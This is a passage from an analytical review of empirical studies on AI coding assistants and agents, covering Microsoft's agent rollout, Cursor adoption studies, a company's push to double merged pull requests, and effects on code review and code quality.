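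### Asking better questions

A survey is good evidence of what people use, what they avoid, how they feel about it and whether they attempted work they would otherwise have skipped, but it can't establish on its own that AI doubled anyone's output. It can also show that one group reports larger gains than another, although the groups may differ in expectations as well as results.

METR mainly recommends that AI companies define the gain they want to measure and ask about value instead of speed. It also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who might give less biased answers than the people using the tools. InfoQ reports that engineering leaders in Atlassian's survey spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did, so managers may see extra work that developers miss. But managers who pushed for the tools have their own reasons to think they work. Redwood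 would rather question employees who understand exactly what each kind of gain means, even if they aren't representative.

To get more careful answers about willingness to pay, METR proposes taking away some participants' AI tools for a month. A respondent who demands half her salary to go without them would then have a real chance of losing them, and so a reason to consider what they are worth to her. METR would also ask what employers would accept, since employers receive most of the benefit. It would repeat the question for other useful tools, such as calendars, because an answer of 29% of salary for AI tools would mean much less if people gave the same answer for those.

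METR also wants to shorten the survey, because many participants complained of fatigue, and to ask the same people the same questions over time. In March 2027, it could compare the gain they report with the 2.5x they forecast. A large difference would show that they judge their own progress poorly, but even an exact match could mean that both estimates were wrong in the same way.

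## What happened when companies introduced agents

Company records show how much work developers finished, regardless of how fast they think they are. Microsoft's records are unusually detailed because the company can match each engineer's use of an AI tool to the pull requests they merged. In early 2026 it offered its engineers two command-line agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and Copilot CLI from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, analysed the rollout up to the end of April.

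### Predicting what adopters would have done

Microsoft didn't assign the agents at random. Claude Code went to particular divisions and individuals, and engineers decided for themselves whether to use what they had. To estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged anyway, the researchers built a synthetic comparison, which predicts one group's output from the output of other groups:

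1. **Pick the adopters.** These were engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January, which the researchers treat as the start of the rollout. Each had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week window beforehand.
2. **Form comparison groups.** The researchers took a sample of similarly active engineers who never used either agent and divided them at random into ten groups. For each group, they calculated the average number of merged pull requests per engineer on every day.
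3. **Learn the relationship.** A statistical model used the 461 days before the rollout to estimate how the adopters' daily average moved with the ten group averages.
4. **Predict.** The model applied that relationship to the next 115 days, giving the number of pull requests the adopters would have merged if nothing had changed for them.
5. **Compare.** The gap between the real number and the prediction is the estimated effect.

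In an invented example, two comparison groups merge 0.4 and 0.6 pull requests per engineer per day before January, and the adopters are always about halfway between them. After the rollout, the two groups rise to 0.44 and 0.64, so the model predicts 0.54 for the adopters. If the adopters actually merge 0.67, the estimated effect is 0.67 ÷ 0.54 − 1, or 24%.

The real estimate was also 24.0%, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. Holidays and company-wide deadlines can't explain it, because they affect adopters and non-adopters alike, but a deadline that mainly affected adopters could. To look for such differences, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with a false rollout date of 6 October 2025, which should have shown no effect. The resulting estimate was −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%.

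This placebo test makes it less likely that adopters were already pulling away from their colleagues in the autumn, although the interval is wide enough to allow a bias of several percentage points. The test can't detect anything that began in January along with the agents, such as a management campaign like the one at a company that set out to double its merged pull requests.

The comparison groups could also have been more varied. A synthetic comparison works best when the groups differ, because the model can then give more weight to those that behave most like the adopters. Ten random samples of non-users all resemble the average non-user, so weighting them differently could do little to improve the match. Groups based on division or product might have matched the adopters more closely.

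The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, but the intervals (17.7% to 44.4% and 7.4% to 35.9%) overlap so much that the drop could be chance. Murphy-Hill and colleagues contrast this with open-source projects that adopted Cursor, where an early gain disappeared within three months. Their data rule out a collapse that fast, but not a slower decline. If the fall from 29% to 20% was real, about a third of the gain had gone by spring.

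### The same engineer in different weeks

A second analysis compares each adopter only with herself. It asks whether she merges more pull requests in weeks when she uses an agent than in weeks when she doesn't:

log(expected pull requests) = engineer's usual level + company-wide level that week + effect of days of use

The first term removes lasting differences between people, such as skill, role or a habit of submitting small changes. The second removes the effects of holidays and anything else that changes output across the company. The remaining variation shows how an engineer's output varies with the number of days she used an agent.

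In weeks when engineers used an agent on three days, they merged 15.0% more pull requests than the same engineers did in weeks when they didn't use one. In weeks when they used it on five or more days, they merged 50.1% more. For an engineer who merges two pull requests in a week without an agent, that would mean 2.3 in a three-day week and about 3 in a week with five or more days of use.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because a useless agent could produce it too. An engineer might merge one pull request for every two days she codes, with or without help, and open the agent whenever she codes. If she codes on two days in a week full of meetings and on four days the next week, she merges one pull request in the first week and two in the second. Her output doubles along with her days of agent use, even though the agent contributed nothing.

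Easier work could have the same effect. An engineer may have eight small bugs that suit an agent one week and a difficult redesign that she prefers to do by hand the next. She would merge more pull requests in the first week even without AI. The result could also understate the agent's effect if engineers use it mainly when they are stuck. Murphy-Hill and colleagues didn't control for hours worked, and they describe the result as an association, so a company shouldn't expect 50% more pull requests from telling everyone to use an agent daily.

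Long-serving engineers also merged more in weeks when they used agents. At three days of use a week, those who had been at Microsoft for 5 to 15 years merged 21.5% more, and people with shorter or longer service gained even more. The earlier trial of Copilot autocomplete at Microsoft had found no clear gain for longer-serving staff. Agents may suit them better than autocomplete, but the trial assigned access at random and this analysis didn't, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The largest gain was among people in their first year, and some of it probably came from learning the job.

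Comments from engineers suggest that some of the extra pull requests were work they would otherwise have avoided. The researchers collected 609 responses from people who had attended an internal event about agents and were presumably keener on them than average. One engineer had split a huge test project into five files, a change they "never would have taken on in the past". A senior engineer described assignments that took five to ten clarifying prompts. Each round lasted 10 to 15 minutes, during which the engineer could review other people's code or attend a meeting.

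### Why Copilot CLI came out ahead

Engineers who used only Copilot CLI merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used it than in weeks when they didn't. For those who used only Claude Code, the difference was 11.4%. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found this surprising, because public comparisons at the time generally favoured Claude Code for unsupervised work.

They say engineers may have used the tools for different tasks, or Copilot CLI may have been better adapted to how Microsoft works, since Microsoft owns the company that makes it but is only a customer for Claude Code. Their survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

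The way Microsoft gave out access makes the first explanation quite plausible. Two large divisions had broad access to Claude Code, so its users probably worked on different products from Copilot CLI users. The comparison also treats one day of use in a week the same as five. If Copilot CLI users opened their tool on more days, they could show a larger gain even if the two tools were equally good. The statistical intervals for the two figures are narrow and far apart, but they account only for chance, which is a smaller concern here than differences in who used each tool and how often.

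Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that Microsoft sells AI tools and encourages its staff to use them, and that this may have influenced the study's questions and interpretation. Shortly after the study period, Microsoft announced that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences and should move to Copilot CLI. The researchers ended their analysis before the announcement so that forced switching wouldn't distort the results.

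### Allowing for time spent coding

The most obvious weakness of comparing an engineer with herself over time is that some weeks are busier than others. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, addressed this with records from 16,223 engineers in Microsoft's Cloud+AI organisation over 43 weeks of 2025. Microsoft logs how long each engineer actively uses a code editor and a web browser, so the researchers could compare weeks with similar amounts of both. They also dropped weeks with less than ten hours of computer activity, because the engineer was usually on leave.

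The researchers measured use by counting Copilot suggestions, prompts and acceptances. The table shows the change in completed pull requests relative to weeks when the same engineer did not use Copilot.

| Copilot use that week | Interactions | All pull requests | Pull requests affecting seven or more files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1–41 | +21.0% | +11% |
| Moderate | 42–164 | +39.4% | +47% |
| High | 165 or more | +40.5% | +70% |

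Controlling for coding time accounts for cases like the earlier example, in which an engineer's output rose only because she coded more. It doesn't account for differences in the type of work between weeks with equal coding hours. Copilot's autocomplete makes suggestions as people type, so 20 hours of writing new code will generate more interactions than 20 hours of tracking down one bug. Writing new code would probably also lead to more pull requests, even without Copilot. Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that easier tasks and bursts of motivation could still explain part of the result.

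The 40.5% is better understood as a gain per hour of coding, because the analysis controls for coding time. Total output may have risen by less. Suppose an engineer normally completes four pull requests in 20 hours of coding and three in 15. With Copilot she completes four in 15 hours and spends the other five in meetings. Her weekly output hasn't changed, but the analysis compares her with a 15-hour week without Copilot and finds a gain of 33%. This makes it doubtful that the estimate is cautious, as the researchers argue, because it leaves out the time Copilot saves.

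Several checks make other explanations less likely. Engineers' use of Copilot in Word, Excel and Teams had almost no relationship with their number of pull requests, although it should have predicted more if enthusiasm for AI were behind the increase. When an engineer used Copilot, her teammates' pull requests rose by only 1% to 2%, and a team deadline should have raised them much more. The increase was steepest for large pull requests, which is hard to explain if people were just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. However, larger pull requests aren't always worth more.

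Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in weeks of heavy Copilot use. Heilman and colleagues take this as evidence that the engineers hadn't simply written more code by reviewing less, but we would expect the same pattern if they got more of everything done in those weeks.

When the researchers counted days of use instead of interactions, the gain in the heaviest-use weeks rose from 40.5% to 54%. They say days of use are largely a proxy for days spent coding. The 2026 rollout study used the same kind of measure, which is another reason to be cautious about its figure of 50.1%.

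Heilman and colleagues studied Copilot in code editors, where it offers autocomplete, chat and an agent. They excluded Copilot CLI, which wasn't generally available for most of the period. An engineer could reach 165 interactions without ever delegating a task to the agent, so the study is evidence about AI assistance in general but only weak evidence about how much agents add.

### Cursor's agent at 24 companies

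Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied Cursor's use by comparing whole organisations instead of individual engineers. Cursor released its agent in November 2024 and later made it the default way of generating code. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, Sarkar used difference-in-differences to compare 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with eight that didn't. After the agent became the default, weekly merges rose by 39% in the organisations with access relative to those without.

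The 39% estimate compares the change in merges at organisations with the agent to the change at those without it. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) wrongly describes the result as organisations with the agent merging 39% more than those without it. If organisations with the agent went from 100 merges a week to 139 while the others stayed at 200, the estimated effect would be 39%, but the organisations with the agent would still merge fewer.

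Schulz adds in *The productivity impact of coding agents* that the number of lines and files per merged pull request didn't change significantly, so the organisations don't seem to have achieved the increase by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The share of changes that developers later reversed, which Sarkar followed for six months, didn't change significantly either, and the share of bug fixes fell slightly. These results are encouraging, but with only 32 organisations, a moderate rise in faults could easily go undetected. Developers also tend to reverse code that breaks something but leave code that works, even if it will be hard to maintain.

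The small comparison group is a more serious problem. If two of the eight organisations happened to freeze their releases or lose staff that spring, the trend for the whole group would fall and Cursor's effect would look larger. The study as a whole covers 1,000 organisations and 86,665 developers, but data from this larger sample show how people used Cursor and don't make the 39% estimate more precise.

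The 24 organisations had also chosen to buy Cursor before it had an agent. Early customers may be growing faster than other companies or be more willing to change how they work. If they were speeding up anyway, the parallel trends assumption would fail.

Sarkar is an academic, but the research relies on Cursor's records of its own customers, so other researchers would need the company's help to repeat it. Schulz, who presents the results on Cursor's website, is the company's president. In Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Cursor reports that it "partnered with" Sarkar on a later study of 500 customers. That study found that the average user's weekly messages rose 44% over the eight months to March 2026, and that complex requests grew about three times as fast as simple ones. Growing use matters to a company that sells AI tools, but it doesn't show how much more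 work the customers finished.

Cursor's agent was also the main tool in METR's early-2025 trial, which found a slowdown in roughly the same period. METR's developers worked through fixed lists of tasks on projects they knew well. Developers at Cursor's customers could take on extra work or do something else while the agent ran, and either would raise the number of merges even if each task took longer. Inexperience with programming doesn't explain METR's result, since Sarkar found that developers with more years of work experience were more likely to accept the agent's code, though accepting code doesn't necessarily save time.

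### Evidence from more companies

Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) is the broadest company study from the second half of 2026. It uses 300 million records from 718 firms, including code changes, task-tracker entries and calendar events. The data came through Jellyfish, a company that analyses engineering teams' work. Because the firms adopted AI at different times, the researchers could compare those that had just adopted it with those that hadn't yet.

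This study's sample of 718 firms is much less vulnerable to one firm's bad quarter than a sample of 32, and its results don't depend on which people within a firm were keenest to use the tools. But the firms chose when to adopt them, and may have done so as they prepared for a big project. Chen and Stratton find that both older assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but that software output rose by less. For agents, they attribute this to code review becoming a bottleneck.

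Other recent accounts are less useful for measuring an effect. *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026) describes a five-month study at Siemens, where developers used Claude Code on large industrial codebases. Evidence on that kind of work is scarce, but Siemens assessed the tool with a 24-question survey on matters such as perceived efficiency and code quality, so the results have the same weaknesses as other self-reports.

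Companies also publish figures on how much of their code AI writes, and *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, lists several. Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it. Stripe, a payments company, merges over 1,300 pull requests a week in which agents wrote all the code. The review treats such figures as measures of adoption, not effect. That seems right, because Stripe's figure doesn't show how many of those changes its developers would have made anyway, or how long they spent writing instructions and checking the results.

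### Who adopted, and what they had used before

In each of these studies, someone chose to adopt the agent, and at Microsoft that choice was far from random. Murphy-Hill and colleagues examined who first tried Copilot CLI among engineers without access to Claude Code, and the strongest predictor was whether colleagues already used it. An engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher if more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had used it in the past two weeks than if none had. For someone with a 2% chance of trying it in a given week, that would raise the chance to about 6%. The odds were also 82% higher if the engineer's own manager used it.

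Busier engineers were also more likely to start using Copilot CLI. Those who had created at least two pull requests a week in late 2025 had 34% higher odds of trying it than those who had created none, and 31% higher odds of continuing. The synthetic comparison can adjust for adopters who were always busier, but it works less well when adoption spreads through teams, because a single team's product launch can raise the output of many adopters at once.

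The 24% also comes from engineers who were using an agent in the first week of the rollout. Those who held back may have disliked the tools for no good reason, or they may have worked on code that agents handle badly. If a company makes agents compulsory, both groups will have to use them, and Microsoft's data doesn't show what they would gain.

The people in the comparison groups also had AI tools. Microsoft's engineers had been able to use Copilot for several years, and by 2026 the version in their code editors included an agent, so someone counted as a non-user in the rollout study may have delegated tasks to it every day. Sarkar's 24 organisations already had Cursor's older features when the agent arrived. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found that 62% of the firms in its sample had adopted GitHub Copilot by mid-2025, and that firms generally bought licences for most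 of their technical staff.

The Microsoft estimate therefore mainly measures what command-line agents added to older AI tools, and the total effect of AI could be larger or smaller. If the older tools had already raised adopters' output by 10%, a further 24% increase would bring the total gain to about 36%. If the older tools had lowered output by 10%, the total gain would be only about 12%.

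## A company that set out to double its merged pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity through AI within twelve months. The company would measure progress by merged pull requests per engineer per month. By April 2026 the company had passed its target, but developers' own use of AI seems to explain only part of the rise, and nobody has measured what the extra pull requests were worth.

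*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers the unnamed company from January 2024 to April 2026. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, along with usage logs from Cursor and Claude Code. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. It is young and keen on AI, and it set no limit on what each developer could spend on the tools, so the results are probably close to the best that a company could have expected at the time.

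### Comparing people who started in different months

Developers who took up AI early were already submitting far more pull requests than their coworkers, so He and colleagues use difference-in-differences. They compare each developer with her own past and subtract the change over the same period among coworkers whose AI use did not change.

The comparison is staggered because people start in different months, but the target applied to everyone from the same day. The researchers therefore can't separate the target's effect from that of anything else that changed across the company that summer.

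The main analysis covers 564 developers who were active in at least three months. According to the logs, 451 of them started using AI at some point and 113 never did. The model is roughly:

log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + company-wide level that month + jump at first use + slope × log(1 + AI-written lines so far)

The last term allows the gain to grow as a developer accumulates AI-written code.

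### How much of the doubling came from AI

The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts merged pull requests and includes engineers' idle months, rose 2.31-fold. Output also rose 2.3-fold among the 246 developers who were active throughout, so new recruits don't explain the increase. But these raw figures include the effect of every other change at the company.

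Developers see a one-off increase of only about 12% when they start using AI, before they have built up any history with it.

The main estimate of 1.46 times combines that jump with the gain from accumulated use, at the level developers had reached by April 2026. The slope is 0.025, so each doubling of a developer's AI-written lines goes with about 1.7% more pull requests. The published figures imply that a typical user had accumulated around 50,000 lines, which makes the log term about 10.8:

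0.11 + 0.025 × 10.8 = 0.38, and e^0.38 = 1.46

On this estimate, someone who submitted 44 pull requests in April 2026 would have submitted about 30 without her own use of AI, still nine more than the average in early 2025. Pressure to meet the target, quicker approvals and AI tools missing from the logs could all have contributed to the remaining rise, but the model can't separate their effects.

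The 1.46 estimate also depends on the assumption that the first AI-written lines add more than later ones. Other plausible curves give estimates between 1.40 and 1.59.

### Why stricter methods found less

He and colleagues also estimated a simpler quantity, the average effect in all months after first use, regardless of how much a developer used AI. They did this with several methods:

| Method | Average effect on pull requests |
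|---|---|
| Comparison with all colleagues, month by month | +22% |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna, which uses only colleagues who haven't started yet | +18%, not statistically significant |
| Borusyak imputation, which predicts output without AI from developers and months without it | +14%, borderline |

The two stricter methods exist because colleagues who started earlier can be a misleading comparison group. Suppose one developer started using AI in March and is still improving, from 26 pull requests in August to 30 in October. Another starts in September and goes from 20 to 24 over the same two months, entirely because of AI. Subtracting the first developer's change from the second's gives an effect of zero. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the method, shows that such "forbidden comparisons" can even make a beneficial treatment look harmful.

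Removing forbidden comparisons raises the estimate in this example but lowered it at the company, so some other difference between the methods must matter more. The most likely cause is the shortage of developers left to compare with. By March and April 2026, only 36 developers still had a month without recorded AI use, and the output of those who hadn't started was rising too. The stricter methods subtract that rise from the users' gain, on the assumption that everyone's output would have risen as much without AI. The small comparison group also makes the results imprecise.

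The subtraction is right if the non-users' output rose because of the target or faster approvals. But about a third of the 113 supposed non-users had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as created by AI, so some of them were evidently benefiting from tools that the logs didn't cover. To that extent, the subtraction makes the estimates too low. An average gain of 14% to 22% is therefore easier to defend than the 1.46, which also relies on the link between accumulated use and output.

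All these methods rely on the parallel trends assumption. In the six months before adoption, future users' output relative to the comparison group ranged from 1% below to 13% above its level just before they started. None of these differences is statistically significant, which is reassuring, but the largest is about the size of the jump at first use.

### Did people just serve the target?

Goodhart's law is a particular worry at a company that has announced a target for pull requests. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes an engineer at another, much larger software company who described having "to merge 3 PRs a week". Some of the engineer's colleagues thought that performance reviews gave such figures more weight than other work. In *Developer Productivity Metrics*, the programmer Kent Beck warns that rewarding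 a measure makes it inaccurate and also leads people to "degrade the system to produce the number".

Pull requests at the company became larger. The median grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. He and colleagues conclude that splitting the same work into smaller pull requests can't alone explain the increase in the number merged.

Splitting work into more pull requests, combined with wordier code, might explain more of the increase. Suppose a feature used to take 100 lines in two pull requests. If an agent writes 240 lines for the same feature and the developer submits them in four, her count doubles and each pull request grows from 50 lines to 60, but customers get nothing extra. The number of files per pull request hardly changed, which makes large-scale splitting less likely but doesn't rule it out.

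Developers could also have filled their quota with easy chores. He and colleagues sorted pull requests by their titles and branch names to see which kinds grew. At April 2026 usage, and without the month-by-month controls behind the 1.46, the model gives these increases per developer:

| Type of pull request | Increase |
|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 2.6x |
| New features | 2.1x |
| Maintenance, such as tests and updates | 1.9x |
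| Unclassified | 1.2x |
| All | 1.8x |

Chores clearly weren't the main source of growth. The ranking of categories is less certain, because a third of pull requests fitted no category and AI tools write more regular titles, which are easier to classify. It is also unclear whether the surge in bug fixes is good news, since developers may have been clearing a backlog of old faults or repairing new ones.

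Longer hours explain little of the gain. The average developer was active on 14 days a month before the target and 15 in April 2026, while pull requests per active day rose from 1.4 to 2.5. Activity far from a developer's normal hours did rise, from 7% to 11% of the total, and active weekend days rose from 0.3 to 0.6 a month. Extra days account for at most about a fifth of the total gain associated with AI.

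These checks test for particular ways of inflating the count, and none of them measures value. An agent makes it easier to raise the count in ways the checks can't detect. A developer could ask it for a dozen small features that no customer wanted, and the data would show a dozen feature pull requests of normal size, submitted on ordinary working days. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker or release records, so they couldn't tell which customer requests developers had met. They suggest comparing the company with similar ones that adopted AI without an official target, which would show how much of the increase the target produced.

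### Who gained

Developers in the top quarter for AI use gained much more than average and light users after they started using it, although there had been no clear difference between the groups' trends beforehand.

Adoption raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, compared with 12% in older ones. The 12% increase isn't statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups is. These figures come from the simpler model without month-by-month controls, which estimates an average effect of 42% instead of 22%. They are therefore more useful for comparing the two groups than for judging the size of either gain. The pattern fits METR's early-2025 trial, in which developers working on large projects about ten years old were slower with AI. The doubling of merged pull requests at this company doesn't mean that a company with mostly old code would see the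 same.

Seniority made less difference. In the same simpler model, the gain was 27% for developers on the lowest rung and between 38% and 42% for those on the three rungs above, and these differences could be due to chance. Managers gained 86%, but they had written little code before, so a few more pull requests made a large percentage difference.

### Whether use causes output

The difference in output between heavy and light users doesn't show that light users would catch up if they used AI more, because productive people may simply use more AI. As in the Microsoft studies, a change in a developer's work could also raise both use and output. A new project with plenty of well-defined tasks might raise both for months, giving the developer high accumulated use as well as high output.

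The connection is also partly mechanical, because anyone who submits more AI-written code accumulates more AI-written lines. He and colleagues count lines only up to the previous month, so the lines from a busy month aren't used to explain that month's output. A busy spell of several months can still bias the estimate, so they describe the slope as an association.

The gain did not grow consistently with time, as it might if people get better with practice. With month-by-month controls, the effect was 27% one month after adoption, 32% after three, 27% after six and 40% after nine. An earlier calculation without those controls had risen to almost double at nine months, so much of that growth came from the company-wide rise. Accumulated lines predict output better than months of experience do. This could be because intensive practice matters more than the passage of time, but also because busy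 developers generate more lines.

At Microsoft, Heilman and colleagues found that an engineer's Copilot use in the previous week barely helped predict this week's output once they accounted for this week's use. This is some evidence against busy spells that carry over from week to week, but it doesn't support the idea that practice raises output later. The test might miss a skill that takes months to build, because it compares neighbouring weeks.

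Better models could also produce a gain that appears to grow with use. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 while usage at the company was climbing. He and colleagues compared AI users with non-users in the same month to look for an extra gain after each release, and found no statistically significant one. When they repeated the test with an invented release in August 2025, the effect was about as large as some of the real ones. With so few non-users left, the test could easily have missed a real improvement, and it can't detect one that helped everybody.

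### What it cost

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. These figures exclude Cursor and the company's in-house agents, so total spending was higher.

If the true gain is 46%, each developer submitted about 14 extra pull requests in April 2026, at roughly $61 each. If it is only 14%, each submitted about five or six extra, at more than $150 each. The $856 spent per developer that month is less than 6% of the cost of a developer who costs the company $15,000 a month, so even a 14% gain would cover it if the extra pull requests were worth as much as the others. This calculation leaves out the time that colleagues spend reviewing the extra pull requests.

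That time was scarce. The company was growing as well as speeding up, so its total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, which roughly doubled the load per reviewer.

### From human to automated review

The company handled the increase mainly by using software to review pull requests. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total number of pull requests more than tripled, people still reviewed over twice as many as before. But the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, and the company deploys all its pull requests automatically.

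Pull requests also received less human review. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed near half. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, but the number they approved without comment doubled.

Pull requests that got a proper human review took longer to merge than before the surge, when 90% of them went from first commit to merge within about 63 hours. That figure peaked near 114 hours in 2025 and was still around 73 in 2026. The figure for all merged pull requests peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because more of them merged without a proper human review. AI-labelled pull requests took about 22% longer in total than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and most of the extra time fell between the first human review and the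 merge. They didn't need more rounds of revision, whereas at the 718 firms Chen and Stratton studied, a larger share of changes needed revision after agents arrived.

How much the company lost by replacing human reviewers depends on which bugs AI reviewers catch. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that developers had later confirmed. The best reviewer, running on Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its five most serious comments in 71.9% of cases. It found 64.2% of the bugs that people had noticed only after the merge, but missed a fifth of those that human reviewers had caught.

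Opus 5 appeared after the period He and colleagues studied. Opus 4.6, the newest model they mention, found only 47.7% of such bugs, and AI reviewers did worse on private company code, where judging a change more often requires knowledge of the wider project. If the company's review software was no better than Opus 4.6, it probably missed more than half of them. Nobody measured how many bugs got through when busy colleagues approved changes without comment, so it is unknown whether the software did worse than they did.

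The company's revert rate, the share of pull requests that developers later undid, stayed about flat. This makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely but is weak evidence that quality held up. As in Sarkar's study of Cursor, the rate misses code that works but is hard to maintain. It also misses subtle faults that developers repair with another pull request. Fewer people were reading the changes, too, so some faults may have gone unnoticed. With three times as many pull requests, a flat rate also means about three times as many reverts.

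After the target was announced, AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverted than others. But developers may have given AI the safer changes, which would produce the same difference even if the code were no better.

He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to go back and fix their AI-written code. Within a week of an AI-labelled pull request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests that developers were busier in general, not especially with repairs. But the data don't show whether a fix concerned the same code, and the test misses faults that a colleague fixed or that took longer than two weeks to surface.

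## Public repositories and whether the gain lasts

Public repositories let researchers follow the same projects for many months and inspect the code, which few company studies could do. But nobody logs who used AI on a public project, so researchers have to infer it from traces the tools leave.

### Finding agents from their traces

Agents leave several kinds of trace in a repository:

- **Configuration files.** Developers can store standing instructions for an agent in the project, in files with names such as .cursorrules or CLAUDE.md.
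- **Co-author lines.** Claude Code normally adds a line to each commit naming Claude as co-author.
- **Branch names and accounts.** Some agents work on branches whose names begin with claude/ or cursor/, or open pull requests from an account of their own.

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, used traces that coding agents leave in repositories to estimate that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted an agent by February 2026. But developers can hide most of these traces. Claude Code has a setting that removes its traces from commits, and Codex lets users change the names of its branches.

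Researchers who look for only one kind of trace can miss most of a coding agent's activity. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories with several methods and found 850,157 Claude Code commits, only 3.3% of which came from the agent's own account. A search of pull requests missed 79% of the projects where commits revealed Claude Code. Codex, however, is easier to find through pull requests. A separate dataset contains 814,522 Codex pull requests, but only 843 Codex commits are identifiable, because projects usually combine its commits when merging them, which removes its name.

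An agent looks less useful than it is when some of the comparison group use it without leaving a trace. Suppose the agent raises output by 30%, and a fifth of the comparison group are hidden users. That group's output rises by 6%, so the measured effect is only about 23% (1.30 ÷ 1.06 = 1.23). Light use also lowers the measured effect. In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, Raida and Hou (2026) examined 2,361 popular projects with agent pull requests in the summer of 2025. The typical project had only one or two such pull requests in three months.

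If developers adopt an agent just as a busy period begins, the agent looks more useful than it is. Company studies have the same problem. New projects also have no earlier output to compare with. Khosravani and Mockus checked 28 projects that used the OpenHands agent and found that 19 had adopted it within a month of being created.

### The Cursor study

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 806 projects that had committed Cursor configuration files, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The projects were generally small, with a median of three contributors.

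The researchers used each project's age, its activity in each of the previous six months and its earlier history to estimate how likely it was to adopt Cursor in a given month. They then matched each adopter with up to three projects that had a similar probability and the same main programming language but never adopted Cursor, which gave them 1,380 comparison projects. The match was imperfect, since adopters averaged 1,076 pull requests before adoption and the comparison projects only 266. Difference-in-differences allows for this gap only if the two groups were growing at the same rate.

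In the first month, Cursor projects made 55% more commits than the model predicted and added three to five times as many lines. By the second month, the gain in commits had fallen to 14.5%, and from the third month neither measure was clearly above the prediction. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, lines added rose by 28.6% and commits by a statistically insignificant 2.6%.

The researchers also ran SonarQube, a program that looks for problems in code without running it. Its warnings rose by 30% on average, and its complexity score by 42%. The score measures how hard code is to follow, and rises when, for example, a programmer puts one condition inside another. Both increases persisted after the extra output had disappeared. In a sample of the warnings, those about naming, leftover code, complexity and style increased the most. Security warnings were much rarer but roughly doubled,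 from 1.8 to 3.8 new ones per project per month.

### Can worse code explain the fade?

Suppose an agent adds gift vouchers to the online shop by inserting a dozen exceptions into the discount code. The vouchers work, but the next developer who changes the tax rules has to understand how every exception affects the price. Programmers call this deferred work technical debt.

To test whether such debt slows projects down, He and colleagues checked whether complexity in one month predicts the number of lines added in the next. Controlling for codebase size and recent output, they estimated a coefficient of −0.718. If both quantities are logarithms, doubling the complexity would reduce the lines added by 39%, since 2^−0.718 is 0.61. The paper reports a reduction of 64.5%, which doesn't match its coefficient.

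The 42% rise in complexity would then reduce later output by about 22%:

1.42^−0.718 = 0.78

That is substantial but far too little to cancel the initial gain. In the same model, Cursor nearly triples the lines added, so complexity would have to more than quadruple to offset the increase. The researchers also conclude that technical debt alone probably can't explain why the gain fades within two months. Lines added are a poor measure of a slowdown in any case, because a developer who spends a month simplifying the voucher code may add very few.

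Their other explanation is that developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Output remained higher in months when somebody was still editing the Cursor configuration files. This fits the explanation, but people also edit these files when they are busy with the project, so the link doesn't show that continued use kept output up.

The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence that the gain in output faded. Three statistical methods show that the output gain came early and faded, but one of them, Callaway–Sant'Anna, shows no clear effect on quality, with estimates of −10% for warnings and −4% for complexity. Most of the extra warnings also seem to come from having more code. After adjusting for codebase size, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, although complexity was still about 9% higher. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) reports a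 similar pattern in Java projects, where agents increased the amount of code by 12.8% but left the number of structural flaws almost unchanged.

### When an agent is the first AI tool

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied much the same method to agents that open pull requests, including Codex, Devin and Claude Code. Most of the projects studied adopted an agent between May and July 2025. The repositories of 401 projects showed no sign of an earlier AI tool, while another 117 already had configuration files for an AI code editor such as Cursor.

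| Average change after adopting an agent | Agent came first | AI editor came first |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings | +18% | +19%, not statistically significant |
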